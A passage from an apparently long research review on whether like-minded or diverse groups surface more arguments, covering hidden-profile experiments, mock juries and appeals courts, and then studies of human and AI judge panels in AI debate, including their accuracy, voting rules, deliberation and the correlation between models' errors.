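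A rival explanation is social comparison, in which people notice where others stand and adjust their own position to compare well with them. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tests the two explanations against each other by having people from opposing camps talk. Social comparison implies that the camps should move further apart, while persuasive arguments theory implies that they should move closer together, since each camp hears arguments it lacked. In two experiments with 455 students, the camps moved much closer together, with only a small shift towards the extremes. They converged less on more popular topics, perhaps because the students had already heard most of the arguments about them.

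A group can become more extreme without anyone in it reasoning badly. In *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Proietti used a formal model to show that this can happen when people update their beliefs in a simple and rational way on the arguments they hear. In *Differentiation without Distancing*, Mäs and Flache (2013) similarly concluded that exchanging arguments can split a whole population into opposing camps if people talk mainly to those who already agree with them, even if nobody wants to be different from anyone else. Their discussion experiment with 96 people supported this.

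But like-minded groups do not always become more extreme. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2021), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, randomly assigned people to small groups to discuss US fiscal policy. The changes in participants' views looked more like people persuading each other on the merits than like the polarization usually found in laboratory studies.

All of these studies measured opinions. They suggest that what people hear depends on whom they talk to, but they do not show how many arguments a group missed.

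### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion could correct a group's mistake if the arguments people have not yet heard favour the other side. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, suspected that discussion often would not correct the mistake.

They illustrated the problem with a three-person group choosing between two options. Suppose three friends are deciding whether to rent a house by the sea or a cabin in the mountains. There are seven reasons to choose the house and four to choose the cabin, all equally good. Every friend knows all four reasons for the cabin. The table shows two ways the reasons for the house might be distributed among the friends.

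| House reasons that everyone knows | Further house reasons that each friend alone knows | Each friend's count before talking | Count if they share everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | House 5, cabin 4 | House 7, cabin 4 |
| 1 | 2 | House 3, cabin 4 | House 7, cabin 4 |

In the first row, the friends slightly prefer the house at first and should end up preferring it more strongly, as persuasive arguments theory predicts. In the second row, all three prefer the cabin at first, and they can discover that the house is better only by sharing what they know. Psychologists call this second situation a hidden profile.

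Stasser and Titus expected groups to leave out some of the reasons their members know. A reason that three people know is more likely to come up than a reason that only one knows, because any of the three can mention it. People also tend to mention reasons that support what they already prefer.

Suppose each friend has a 40% chance of mentioning any reason they know. A reason that all three know then has a 78% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), compared with 40% for a reason that only one of them knows. Each friend doesn't know four of the reasons for the house and will hear 1.6 of them on average (4 × 0.4). This raises their count for the house from 3 to 4.6, just enough to beat the cabin.

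Now suppose the friends are only half as likely to mention reasons for the house because they prefer the cabin. Each friend hears an average of 0.8 new reasons for the house and ends up with 3.8 for the house and 4 for the cabin. They rent the cabin, although between them they knew enough to choose the house.

To test this, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. When every student read everything about the candidates, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read about all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, although together the four students had read about all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

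Discussion often made the students' choices worse. In the groups where the researchers arranged the information to favour B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. Seven of the 38 groups chose A, and each happened to include at least two students who had preferred A from the start.

Before and after the discussion, Stasser and Titus asked students to write down everything they remembered about the candidates. Afterwards, students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but not significantly more of his bad points, which usually only one student knew. Stasser and Titus did not record what the groups said, so the missing facts may have gone unsaid, or someone may have mentioned them but few others remembered them.

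Other researchers have replicated the main result many times. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to choose the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

Discussing facts that only one person knows seems to matter more to a group's decision than the total number of facts discussed. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everybody knew, but only the amount they discussed the facts known to one member affected the quality of their decisions.

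Hearing a fact also does not always change a person's mind. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* describes findings that people stick to a mistaken first preference even without a group to influence them. In its experiment, participants who listed and organised all the information were more likely to identify the best option.

### When members disagree before they start talking

In a hidden profile, group members are like-minded because they have seen similarly misleading parts of the evidence. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether a group would uncover more of the evidence if its members disagreed.

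Students acted as a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates, with ten facts about each. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six facts per candidate, which showed C with three good points and three bad ones, and each of the others with four good and two bad. Most students therefore preferred one of the weaker candidates.

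Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked the students which candidate they preferred and used the answers to form groups of three. Together, the three sheets in each group contained all 40 facts. The groups discussed the candidates on camera without their sheets, and a coder who did not know the hypotheses noted which facts they mentioned.

In 19 control groups, every student had read all 40 facts, and all of these groups chose C. The table gives the results for the other groups.

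| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Facts about C mentioned | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 46% | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 58% | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 77% | 62% |

Across all four candidates, the groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the facts (about 28 of 40), and the like-minded groups mentioned 54% (about 22). One like-minded group mentioned no facts at all. Its members told each other which candidate they preferred, found that they agreed, and ended the discussion.

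This is probably the clearest evidence that like-minded groups cover fewer arguments. Every group had the same 40 facts between its members, so the like-minded groups left out facts that one of their members had read a few minutes earlier. Outside the laboratory, like-minded people may also start with fewer different facts between them, a difference the experiment deliberately excluded.

The second row of the table is the most surprising. In about a quarter of these groups, members who all started out wrong ended up choosing a candidate none of them had preferred. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute this mainly to a more thorough discussion. People who disagreed talked longer, repeated facts more often, and said more about C. They also spent a smaller share of the discussion repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported their own preference.

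There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance. In a similar 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus gave some groups conflicting information, and those groups chose the best candidate no more often than groups without the conflict (12% compared with 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the conflicting information had often failed to produce the intended disagreement. In their own experiment, they formed groups based on the preferences students had stated, which solved this problem but meant they could not assign students entirely at random.

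Groups that mentioned more of the facts also did not always make better decisions. When all three members preferred different candidates, groups mentioned 74% of the facts, and 43% of the groups chose C. When two members agreed and one disagreed, groups mentioned 67% of the facts, and 44% of the groups chose C. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that C was so clearly the best candidate that a group could discover this without hearing all the facts.

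The disagreements in this experiment were also shallow. The students had no reason to be attached to their preferences, which they had formed in the previous half hour from slightly different sheets. By contrast, a parent who is sure that sugar makes children hyperactive has usually believed it for years. Disagreement about a long-held belief might lead people to find even more evidence, or to stop listening.

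### All-White and racially mixed juries

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, also counted facts, but the groups differed in racial makeup instead of preferences. He recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them at a courthouse for jury duty, and formed 29 mock juries of six. Fourteen were all White, and 15 had four White and two Black members. The juries watched a 30-minute video about the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault and then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

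Coders watched recordings of the deliberations, using a checklist of 46 facts from the trial. They could see the jurors' race but did not know what Sommers expected to find.

| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the trial mentioned | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Inaccurate statements | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Race-related issues raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Minutes of deliberation | 50.7 | 38.5 |

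Mixed juries covered about 66% of the facts on the checklist, compared with 56% for all-White juries, and left fewer mistakes uncorrected. They also tended to mention more evidence they wished the lawyers had presented, such as fingerprints, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

White jurors raised most of the additional facts. Sommers recorded who first raised each fact. White jurors raised 5.27 facts each on average in mixed juries and 4.32 in all-White juries, while Black jurors raised 4.70. Of the 4.6 more facts that a mixed jury raised than an all-White jury, its four White members therefore account for 3.8 (4 × 0.95) and its two Black members for about 0.8 (2 × 0.38).

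Black jurors accounted for more of the difference in race-related issues. In all five all-White juries where someone mentioned racism, another juror objected that it was not relevant. This happened in only two of the nine mixed juries where someone mentioned it. An objection like this can stop an argument before anyone has developed it, which a count of topics would not show.

A racially mixed jury does not necessarily have more varied opinions. Before deliberating, 50.5% of people in all-White juries thought the defendant was guilty, compared with 30.7% in mixed juries, so the all-White juries were more evenly divided on the verdict. If facts came up because jurors disagreed about the verdict, the all-White juries should have mentioned more of them.

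The White jurors' opinions also differed before anyone spoke, with about 34% of those in mixed juries favouring a guilty verdict, compared with about half of those in all-White juries. They had seen the same video, and all they knew about their fellow jurors was who was in the room. Sommers thinks that sitting with Black jurors may have reminded White jurors to guard against prejudice, so that they followed the trial more carefully. He did not measure this directly and acknowledges that they may simply have wanted the group's approval.

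Whatever the reason, the group's composition changed what people said, even when they were not the ones who made it diverse. These jurors could see whom they had to persuade, unlike a debater that knows nothing about its judges, and they needed a unanimous verdict.

The experiment cannot show whether mixed juries reached better verdicts. The case had no agreed right answer, and only one of the 29 juries convicted, so the verdicts varied too little to compare. The experiment also involved just one trial, in one county, with a Black defendant. Sommers doubts that a mixed jury would make White jurors worry about prejudice if the defendant were White.

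### The cost in time and friction

In both experiments, the groups that covered more facts also talked for longer. Groups that disagreed about the pilot took 25.8 minutes on average, and like-minded groups took 15.2. The like-minded groups mentioned more facts per minute, about 1.4 compared with 1.1, and all-White juries also mentioned slightly more per minute than mixed ones. A group will usually mention the obvious facts first and need longer to reach the others, so a lower rate doesn't mean that the longer discussions wasted time.

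It does suggest that a diverse group needs time to talk. If disagreement among judges improves coverage mainly by prolonging the discussion, it would help little in an AI debate with a word limit unless the organisers let judges ask for more rounds or deliberate for as long as they need.

Diversity can also make groups less pleasant and less effective. Sommers cites research in which various kinds of diversity reduced the amount and quality of communication, weakened morale and led members to leave. Performance suffers most when the task is simple or when everyone has to agree on one answer. In one study he describes, White participants enjoyed a brainstorming task more in all-White groups, although the mixed groups had more creative and workable ideas. The jurors in his own study reported about the same amount of conflict in both kinds of jury, but they had to work together for only an hour.

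People may also keep their disagreement to themselves. Sommers put two Black jurors on each mixed jury partly because a lone member of a minority is more likely to stay quiet. In the pilot experiment, a single dissenter was enough to improve the discussion, but the dissenter faced only two other people. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues advise organisations to include several different opinions in a group, because one person facing a large majority is under more pressure to conform.

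Group members may share more of what they know if they know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. When some members had clues that nobody else had, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information. People who know each other are often like-minded, so choosing strangers to make a panel diverse could make its members less willing to share what they know.

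Organisers can also change a group's procedure instead of its members. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more information, including facts that only one member knew, than groups that talked freely. Debate may therefore already provide some of what a diverse group would add.

### Appeals-court panels

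Courts resemble AI debate more closely than committees do, because lawyers on each side make the arguments and a panel of judges decides. In the United States, three judges usually hear a federal appeal, and researchers often use the appointing president's party as a rough guide to a judge's viewpoint.

Cass Sunstein and colleagues compared these judges' votes in many areas of law. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted more liberally when they sat with two other Democratic appointees than when they sat with two Republican appointees. Republican appointees likewise voted more conservatively when they sat with other Republican appointees. On abortion and the death penalty, however, judges tended to vote in line with their own party's views whoever their colleagues were.

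Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller (1998) studied court cases about government agencies' decisions. Under the legal doctrine of the time, judges were supposed to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, even if they preferred another. When this conflicted with the political preferences of a panel's majority, the panel was more likely to follow the doctrine if the third judge came from the other party. Cross and Tiller described this judge as a potential whistleblower who could write a dissent exposing the majority's failure to apply the law.

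These studies show that a judge's vote depends partly on who else is on the panel, but not that the like-minded panels missed an argument. A judge might change their vote because a colleague raised a point they had overlooked, because writing a dissent is a lot of work, or because they would rather compromise than provoke a dissent. Under the whistleblower explanation, the majority already knows the relevant doctrine, and the third judge makes it harder to ignore an argument that everyone has heard.

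Votes can also stay the same when the arguments change. A judge from the other party might raise a new objection, and the majority might consider it and reject it. The votes would then be the same as if nobody had thought of the objection. To tell the difference, researchers would need a record of the judges' discussions, which are private. A more practical test would be to compare the questions that like-minded and mixed panels ask lawyers in public hearings.

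The lawyers' written arguments would also be worth comparing, but with some care, because lawyers often write them before they know which judges will hear the case and so have to allow for several kinds of panel. If they learn the judges' names before the hearing, any change in what they emphasise would show how they adapt to a particular panel.

### Like-minded crowds that became more accurate

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) provides the strongest reason to doubt that like-minded people must lead each other into error. Participants in all-Democrat or all-Republican groups estimated figures on politically charged subjects, and could revise their estimates after seeing the average answer of some of their peers. The groups became more accurate, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together.

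A like-minded group's average answer improves when the people furthest from the truth are the most willing to revise their answers. Suppose the right answer is 9, and three like-minded people guess 10, 12 and 20, so their average is 14. If only the person who guessed 20 is unsure, they might see that the others average 11 and move halfway towards them, to 15.5, which lowers the group's average to 12.5. If instead only the person who guessed 10 is unsure, they might see that the others average 16 and move halfway, to 13, which raises the group's average to 15.

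Nobody in this example learns a new argument. Becker and colleagues' participants also saw each other's numbers but not their reasons, so the experiment does not contradict the evidence from the pilot committees and the mock juries. Like-minded people can correct some of each other's errors without increasing argument coverage. This works less well if they all make the same mistake. If all three people had guessed 14, none of them would have seen a reason to change until someone told them a fact they did not know.

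## What happens when panels judge AI debates?

Judges on a debate panel have all read the same transcript, so they have few facts to share that the others don't already know, unlike the committee members choosing a pilot. They can combine their verdicts by voting, or discuss the debate, in which case they may change their minds.

Carro and colleagues tested both, using verdicts from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges. They measured how often the judges were right but did not analyse which arguments came up.

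### Ten topics with a true and a false belief about each

The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and quantum computers. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true general belief and a false one. The false belief about supersonic aircraft, for example, was that nobody has built one that flies reliably.

They also wrote ten pairs of more specific statements per topic. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Someone who believes supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably choose the false statement.

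Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each had to argue from the general belief that matched its statement. In each round, they wrote their arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's. In the first round of the supersonic debate, one pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers presented each debate in both orders, making 200 versions.

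About half of the judges began with the true general belief (informed judges) and half with the false one (misinformed judges). Each judge chose a specific statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate.

These beliefs were weak compared with a parent's certainty about sugar. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and people's average confidence before the debates was below 60. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

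### People judging alone

The 92 people who judged a debate alone were right 41.3% of the time before reading it and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Misinformed judges improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while informed judges improved from 61.7% to 70.2%.

Among 80 other people, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. They had started ten points more accurate than the debate group, so the debate group had more mistakes to correct. The final gap in accuracy, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, is small enough to be due to chance.

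Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people asked about the debated statement. This suggests that the debates changed some people's general beliefs, but their accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

### Panels assembled after the fact

Carro and colleagues took individual verdicts from people who had read the same debate and sorted them into 72 groups of three, so nobody voted as part of a panel. Some of these people had judged alone and others went on to discuss the debate, but the groups include only verdicts given before any discussion.

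Each panel's verdict was calculated twice, once by majority vote and once with each person's vote weighted in proportion to their confidence.

| Percentage of correct verdicts | Before debate | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person judging alone | 41.3 | 57.6 | 16.3 |
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | 19.4 |
| Three people, weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 | 19.4 |

All three gains are statistically significant, but Carro and colleagues did not directly test whether panels beat single judges. The first row also describes a partly different set of people, so it is fairer to compare the panels with their own members. Individually, 19.9% of those members switched to the right statement and 6.9% switched away from it, a net gain of 13.0 points, compared with 19.4 points for their panels.

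The extra gain makes voting look more useful than it probably was. If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If panel members were right 45.4% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it, a gain of 13.0 points, majority voting would produce exactly the 43.1% and 62.5% in the table. The paper does not report the members' own accuracy, so the 45.4% is a guess chosen to fit. If it is about right, voting made panels only four points more accurate than their members after the debate. The rest of the extra gain would come from the vote before the debate, which made panels slightly less accurate than their members because the members were wrong more often than right.

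Weighted voting's lead over majority voting is also small. After the debate, it was right in 47 of the 72 panels, compared with 45 for majority voting, and it was already two panels ahead before the debate. The evidence that people's confidence was informative is somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts.

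The members' starting beliefs mattered much more than the voting rule. Half of the panels had a majority of informed judges, and their majority verdicts improved from 66.7% to 83.3% correct. The other half had a majority of misinformed judges and improved from 19.4% to 41.7%, which is still worse than chance. Both groups read the same kinds of transcripts, and the debaters didn't know the judges' beliefs, so the gap reflects how the judges responded to the arguments rather than differences in the arguments themselves.

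### Discussion among people

In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then entered an online chat room. Each room had two to four judges and a coordinator from the research team, who posted neutral prompts to get everyone to contribute. The chats lasted three to ten minutes.

The chat discussion made the judges more confident but not more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before it and 62.2% after it. Six people switched to the right statement and seven switched to the wrong one. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

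Before they started talking, the discussion participants were already as accurate as the voting panels and more accurate than the 92 people who had judged alone. With samples of this size, differences between groups of participants can be as large as differences between methods. The higher accuracy after discussion (62.2%, compared with 57.6% for judging alone) therefore doesn't show that discussion works better.

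One likely reason discussion had so little effect is that nobody had much to add, since everyone in a room had read the same debate and few of them knew the subject well. A panel with varied expertise might have had more to discuss.

### One person and two AI judges

Carro and colleagues also put 105 people into chats with two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One AI judge had the true general belief and defended the true statement, while the other had the false belief and defended the false statement. People could write up to 50 words in each of three turns, and the researchers did not tell them that the other judges were AI models.

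People's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the chat, but neither change was significant. The AI judges became more accurate after the debate, then lost most of that gain. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 98.8% and then fell to 88.4% for informed AI judges, and rose from 22.1% to 32.6% and then fell to 24.4% for misinformed ones.

The arrangement gave each person something close to a second debate, in which two AI models again argued for opposite statements. It does not show what would happen if people and AI judges each brought their own view. People with false beliefs ended up more accurate than AI judges with false beliefs (41.7% versus 24.4%), possibly because the AI judges had instructions to keep their beliefs in mind.

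### Giving an AI judge a false belief

When the researchers assigned no belief to five commercial AI models, the models were right between 85% and 93% of the time before reading a debate. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved significantly afterwards, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Three small open-weight models all became less accurate on average, mainly when the correct argument came second. Google's Gemma-3-4B judged 67.7% of debates correctly when the correct argument came first, but only 27.3% when it came second. This fits with *When does debate help a weak judge*, which found that debate improved on consultancy only for judges above a certain level of capability.

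Carro and colleagues created misinformed AI judges by writing the false belief into the model's instructions. They gave other copies of the model the true belief, so that roughly half began on each side. Average accuracy therefore started at about 50% for most models. The useful evidence in this study is how an AI panel's score changed, since a score of 50% or 60% does not mean that AI panels are poor judges in general.

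The instructions were also somewhat contradictory. They told each judge to respond authentically from its assigned perspective, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may have kept its false belief because it was following instructions, rather than because it found the arguments weak.

Debate moved GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief it had been given, and its misinformed copies fell from 16.7% correct to 5.6%. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate whichever belief it started with, and its misinformed copies rose from 3.5% correct to 20.2%.

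### How the AI panels worked

Each AI panel had three or seven judges. The like-minded panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew their members at random from five models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each member also received a persona that specified religion, race, gender, political affiliation and whether the person had a physical disability.

"Like-minded" here means only that the judges on a panel shared the same underlying model. Every panel included both informed and misinformed judges, split two to one or four to three, so no panel was united in its belief about the topic. The study did not test the kind of panel that worries people most, one whose members all start with the same mistake.

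During deliberation, the judges shared their main points in one round, replied to each other in the next, and then gave final verdicts. The table shows the percentage of individual judges who were right when the panel did not have to agree.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 3 judges | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Like-minded, 7 judges | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
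| Diverse, 3 judges | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

Deliberation improved accuracy by six points in the diverse seven-judge panels, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy fell by about three points after deliberation in the like-minded seven-judge panels. That fall is not statistically significant, but the difference between the two changes is. The three-judge panels show a similar pattern that could be due to chance.

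The improvement over the whole procedure was smaller, because accuracy in the diverse seven-judge panels had dropped by three points after the debate. The panels finished three points above where they had started.

Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the methods, and it more than doubles the number of verdicts the organisers have to pay for.

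### Voting and forced agreement

The researchers tested voting only with like-minded AI panels. After the debate, three-judge panels were right 53.8% of the time with majority voting and 55.3% with weighted voting. Neither was significantly more accurate than the panels had been before the debate. Weighted voting was significantly more accurate than deliberation, with which the panels were right 50.0% of the time.

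In larger panels, weighting gave confident minorities a better chance of winning. When four of seven judges were misinformed, majority voting produced the right verdict in 20.7% of panels after the debate, compared with 42.9% for weighted voting. When four of the seven were informed, weighting lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 81.3% because the misinformed minority sometimes outvoted them.

Requiring like-minded three-judge panels to reach a consensus made them less accurate. The majority was right in 49.0% of panels before deliberation, while the agreed verdict was right in 44.0%. Almost all of the decline occurred in panels where informed judges were in the majority. Twenty of these 188 panels had the right answer before deliberation but not after, and none changed in the other direction.

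The way the researchers scored disagreements may explain some of the fall in accuracy. Of the 386 panels, 24 lost the right answer and five gained it. About 16 panels never reached agreement, and Carro and colleagues counted these as wrong. If most of the deadlocked panels began with a correct majority, then in many of the 24 losses nobody persuaded the majority to change its answer. Using the majority's verdict whenever a panel could not agree might avoid much of the fall.

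### Who gives way to whom

Judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answers during deliberation. In like-minded three-judge panels, 25.1% of judges in the minority did so, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

This would be useful if most of the judges who gave way were mistaken. The table shows how often minority judges with each starting belief switched to the other answer.

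| Panel | Informed judges who gave up the right answer (%) | Misinformed judges who adopted the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 3 judges | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Like-minded, 7 judges | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1 | 27.8 |

Judges with the right answer gave way more often than judges with the wrong one in like-minded panels, but less often in diverse panels. The reversal is statistically significant for panels of seven judges but not for panels of three.

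Low confidence does not explain why the informed judges gave way. In like-minded three-judge panels, informed minority judges reported an average confidence of 81.5, compared with 78.7 for misinformed ones. The informed judges also faced less confident majorities than the misinformed judges did.

Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may be more persuasive when judges share a model, which would challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also mention that misinformed judges may have been more committed to the belief in their instructions. The claim about lying concerns two debaters competing for a judge's vote. Judges in deliberation have no reward for winning and can stop arguing at any time, so an informed judge who gives way is only indirect evidence against that claim.

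Mixing models does not always prevent this problem. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had AI models of differing ability discuss questions. Accuracy sometimes fell as the discussion went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models frequently abandoned correct answers for incorrect ones. Researchers call this setup multi-agent debate, but it is closer to deliberation, because the models are trying to reach an answer together.

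If a judge explains why the US could ban supersonic flights, then gives in and votes with the majority, the other judges have still heard the explanation. A panel could therefore hear every relevant point and still reach the wrong verdict, and its accuracy score would be the same as that of a panel that reached the wrong verdict without hearing those points.

### Whether diversity caused the improvement

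The diverse panels differed from the like-minded ones in two ways: their members had different underlying models and also had personas. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference helped.

Their figures suggest that the personas had an unintended effect. The diverse panels were already about nine to eleven points more accurate before anyone read a debate. The choice of models does not seem to explain this. When the researchers tested the same five models individually, with an assigned belief but no persona, average accuracy before the debate was about 52%, almost the same as for the like-minded panels.

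Most of the difference came from the misinformed judges. Before the debate, 70.5% of judges in diverse three-judge panels were right when two of the three were informed, and 49.2% were right when only one was. These averages imply that informed judges were right about 92% of the time and misinformed judges about 28%. Misinformed copies of the five models were right only 11% of the time on average when tested individually without personas. Describing a judge's religion, gender and politics may have weakened the effect of the false belief in the same instructions.

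The misinformed judges in diverse panels may have held their false beliefs less firmly, which would make them easier to correct. Even simply following the majority would then do less harm. After the debate, diverse panels with four judges assigned false beliefs and three assigned true ones averaged 3.7 right answers out of seven, compared with 3.1 for like-minded panels with the same split. The judges with the right answer were therefore more often in the majority in diverse panels.

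Diversity may still have helped. The misinformed judges in the diverse panels may have changed their minds because a different model made a point that another copy of their own model would not have made. To test this, researchers could use five models without personas, or one model with five personas, and check before the debate that the misinformed judges accept their false beliefs equally often.

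They could also let the diverse panels vote, which Carro and colleagues did not try. In the diverse seven-judge panels, informed judges were right about 93% of the time after the debate and misinformed judges about 24%. If they had erred independently, a majority vote without deliberation would have been right in roughly 73% of panels, well above the individual judges' 58.3% accuracy at that stage. But judges who have read the same misleading argument are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the actual figure could be considerably lower.

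### Personas on a panel that votes

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, gave AI judges different personas but used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, for all of them. The personas included a retired ethics professor, a technology entrepreneur and a social worker. Debaters argued over which of two AI-written responses to a request was better. In the version they used for this comparison, three debaters defended each response in a single round. The panel of judges then read the transcript and voted without discussing it.

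A verdict counted as correct if it agreed with human preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Panel | Without personas | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| 5 judges | 81.3 | 85.1 |

Personas helped mostly on subjective tasks such as creative writing and ethics, where accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.9%. On coding, mathematics and factual questions, it rose only from 80.1% to 80.6%. This suggests that personas alone would have made little difference on Carro and colleagues' factual questions, unless the personas weakened the false beliefs.

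The larger improvement came from using five judges instead of one, even without personas. This is surprising because the five were copies of one model reading the same transcript. Some of the improvement may come from the debate itself. The single judge's 72.5% matches the score that Harrasse and colleagues report for GPT-4-Turbo choosing a response with no debate. If the two scores are the same measurement, the comparison changes both the number of judges and whether there was a debate.

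A panel can also agree with human preferences without being right. A panel with varied personas could match people's tastes more closely on a poem without noticing anything new about it.

### What the judges said to each other

Carro and colleagues used the same finished debates for every panel, so a panel's make-up could not affect what the debaters wrote. Any new arguments could only have come from the judges during deliberation.

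The AI judges left a written record of the points they raised. In the first round, each judge was asked for the key points it wanted to raise with the others, and in the next round for any issues that were still unresolved. Carro and colleagues report how verdicts and confidence changed, but not how many different points the judges raised or whether diverse panels raised more. They have published their data, so another researcher could try to count the points.

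The count might underestimate what diverse AI judges can contribute. The judges were instructed not to use general knowledge and to rely only on their assigned belief and on arguments from the debate and the deliberation. A judge that remembered a relevant fact about Concorde was not supposed to mention it unless a debater had. It could still point out a contradiction or a weak inference, but had little freedom to supply missing evidence. The people in the chat rooms could use anything they already knew, though the researchers had asked them not to look anything up.

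Harrasse and colleagues come closer to measuring the judges' arguments, because each of their judges wrote an explanation of its verdict. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. The average similarity was 0.67 for judges without personas and 0.31 for judges with them, so the personas made the explanations much more varied.

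Some of that variety may be in the wording. An ethics professor and an entrepreneur could both object that a response contains a factual error, one calling it misleading and the other calling it a risk to customers. Their explanations would differ on this measure even though they make the same point. The researchers also examined 50 disagreements between judges and found a clear reason for 96% of them, such as one judge caring more about accuracy and another about completeness. This is better evidence that the judges paid attention to different things. But 94% of the explanations referred explicitly to the debate, so much of the variety may have come from judges choosing among arguments the debaters had already made.

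## Do several AI models bring several viewpoints?

The obvious way to make a panel of AI judges diverse is to use models from several companies. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, panels like this became more accurate when they deliberated, but their members also had personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

Mixing models improves a panel's verdict if the models get different questions wrong, and it broadens the range of arguments if they think of different points. Researchers have measured differences in the points models raise much less directly than differences in their errors.

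### How many votes a panel is worth

A majority vote cannot correct mistakes that most of the judges share. Statisticians measure the overlap between judges' mistakes with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same questions.

Suppose there are n judges, and each judge's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it scatters). The variance of their average error is

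σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent judges, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent judges. A hundred such judges count as 1.98, and adding more never raises the figure above 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows.

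The number of effective votes measures how much error a panel averages away, not how many viewpoints it has. A judge who nearly always agrees with the others could still be the only one to notice a particular flaw.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. On three other sets of questions, including one where the models chose the better of two AI-written responses, the judges were worth between 1.99 and 2.48 votes.

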